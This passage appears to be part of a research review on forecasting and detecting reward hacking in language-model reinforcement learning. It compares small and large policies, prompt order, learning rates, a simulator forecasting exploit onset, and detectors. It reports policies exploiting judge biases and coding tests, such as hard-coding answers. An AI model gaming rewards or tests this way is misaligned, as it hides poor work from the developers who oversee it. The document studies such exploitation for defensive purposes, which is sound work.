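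Other results suggest that a small policy can either overstate or understate what a larger one will exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models shift more strongly toward simple features such as length, so a small policy might exaggerate length bias. It may also understate exploits that take skill. In programming experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the larger of two models from the same family exploited the tests far more often.

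In the "silver" experiments by Prime Intellect, the message against writing about metals sped up the exploit in both the 1-billion-parameter and the 3-billion-parameter model. When a message permitted the models to optimize for any scoring pattern, use of "silver" rose sharply at step 51 in the small model, sooner than with no message, but did not do so within 100 steps in the larger one. A developer relying on the small model would have expected permission to speed up the exploit in the larger model, where it seems to have delayed it.

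The best evidence for transfer between policy sizes is SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to runs of a small policy and used to forecast a larger one. They still measured the larger policy's starting rates of cheating and correct answers, which is probably safer than assuming those rates match the small policy's.

They also used the simulator to choose the order of the training prompts. Across eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. Four orders chosen using the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. This comparison somewhat favors the chosen orders, because one of the standard orders put the prompts most likely to elicit cheating first.

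### Matching the prompts and the learning rate

A probe on the wrong prompts can miss exploitation completely. In the math-judge runs, policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, so a probe on easy ones would have made every judge look safe. A developer can make this mistake by stopping the full run early and using it as the probe, if that run goes from easy to hard prompts. The developer can avoid this by drawing the probe's prompts from the whole run, but the probe then no longer reproduces the run's opening steps.

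A small sample of prompts may also leave out important ones. SimHack estimates how much rewarding an exploit on one prompt increases cheating on others. On the highest-ranked prompt, the policy had written a program that returned fixed answers for a few inputs. Without that prompt, cheating might spread more slowly.

Raising the learning rate could shorten a probe. In the simplified model, doubling the learning rate halves the time to takeover for every pattern, so their order stays the same. Real training is less predictable. When Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt or the prompt order, SimHack usually predicted whether onset would come earlier or later, but the simulated and real curves didn't always match. They also forecast only one kind of exploit at a time, so their results don't show whether a higher learning rate preserves the order in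 which a policy exploits several biases.

### The missing test for language model judges

No published study appears to compare short optimization runs against language model judges with exploitation in the corresponding full runs. Deng and colleagues come closest, but they forecast from full-length runs of a smaller policy, and the exploits involve programming tests instead of a judge's biases. Wang, Tang and colleagues used short runs, but their agents played games and they measured task success.

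Researchers could do much of this test without new training, because the early steps of a full run are a short run. They could forecast from the first 50, 100 or 200 steps of many logged runs, then check which biases the policy exploited later. Deng and colleagues plan to release step-by-step records of their 325 runs, which would allow such a test for coding exploits. A test for judges would need similar records for many judges, including some that no policy exploited, so that researchers could measure false alarms.

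### Recognizing exploitation in a short run

A probe shows which behaviors the judge rewards, but the developer still has to decide whether they are exploitation. If answers get longer and score higher, they may contain more useful information or only more padding. All the studies above that identify exploitation use some measure of quality besides the training reward, such as a hidden answer key, a complete set of tests or a second judge. If the second judge is also a model, it may share the first judge's biases.

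Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors for video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true reward falls by more than 0.5. On 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of exploitation, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These figures measure how well the detectors recognize exploitation in completed episodes, not how well they forecast it. The method also depends on knowing the true reward, which in these environments could be a score for finishing the game, and few language tasks have an equivalent.

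Slow learning can also look like exploitation in a short run. Wang, Tang and colleagues flagged a reward function when the agent earned a high reward but seldom completed the task. This rule can catch real failures, such as when an agent rewarded for every step forward learned to walk in circles. But in KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the rule. They suspect that the rule had raised false alarms and prompted harmful revisions, though this comparison also used only three seeds.

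A short run can also miss a problem, because true quality usually rises before it falls. Early in training, a policy can improve overall while a harmful behavior is still rare, so a developer who checks only average quality may see nothing wrong.

Human comparisons provide an independent check, but a short run changes the policy less, so detecting a decline takes more comparisons. If people prefer the new policy's answers to the old policy's 40% of the time, a developer needs about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level. At 45%, the developer needs about 780.
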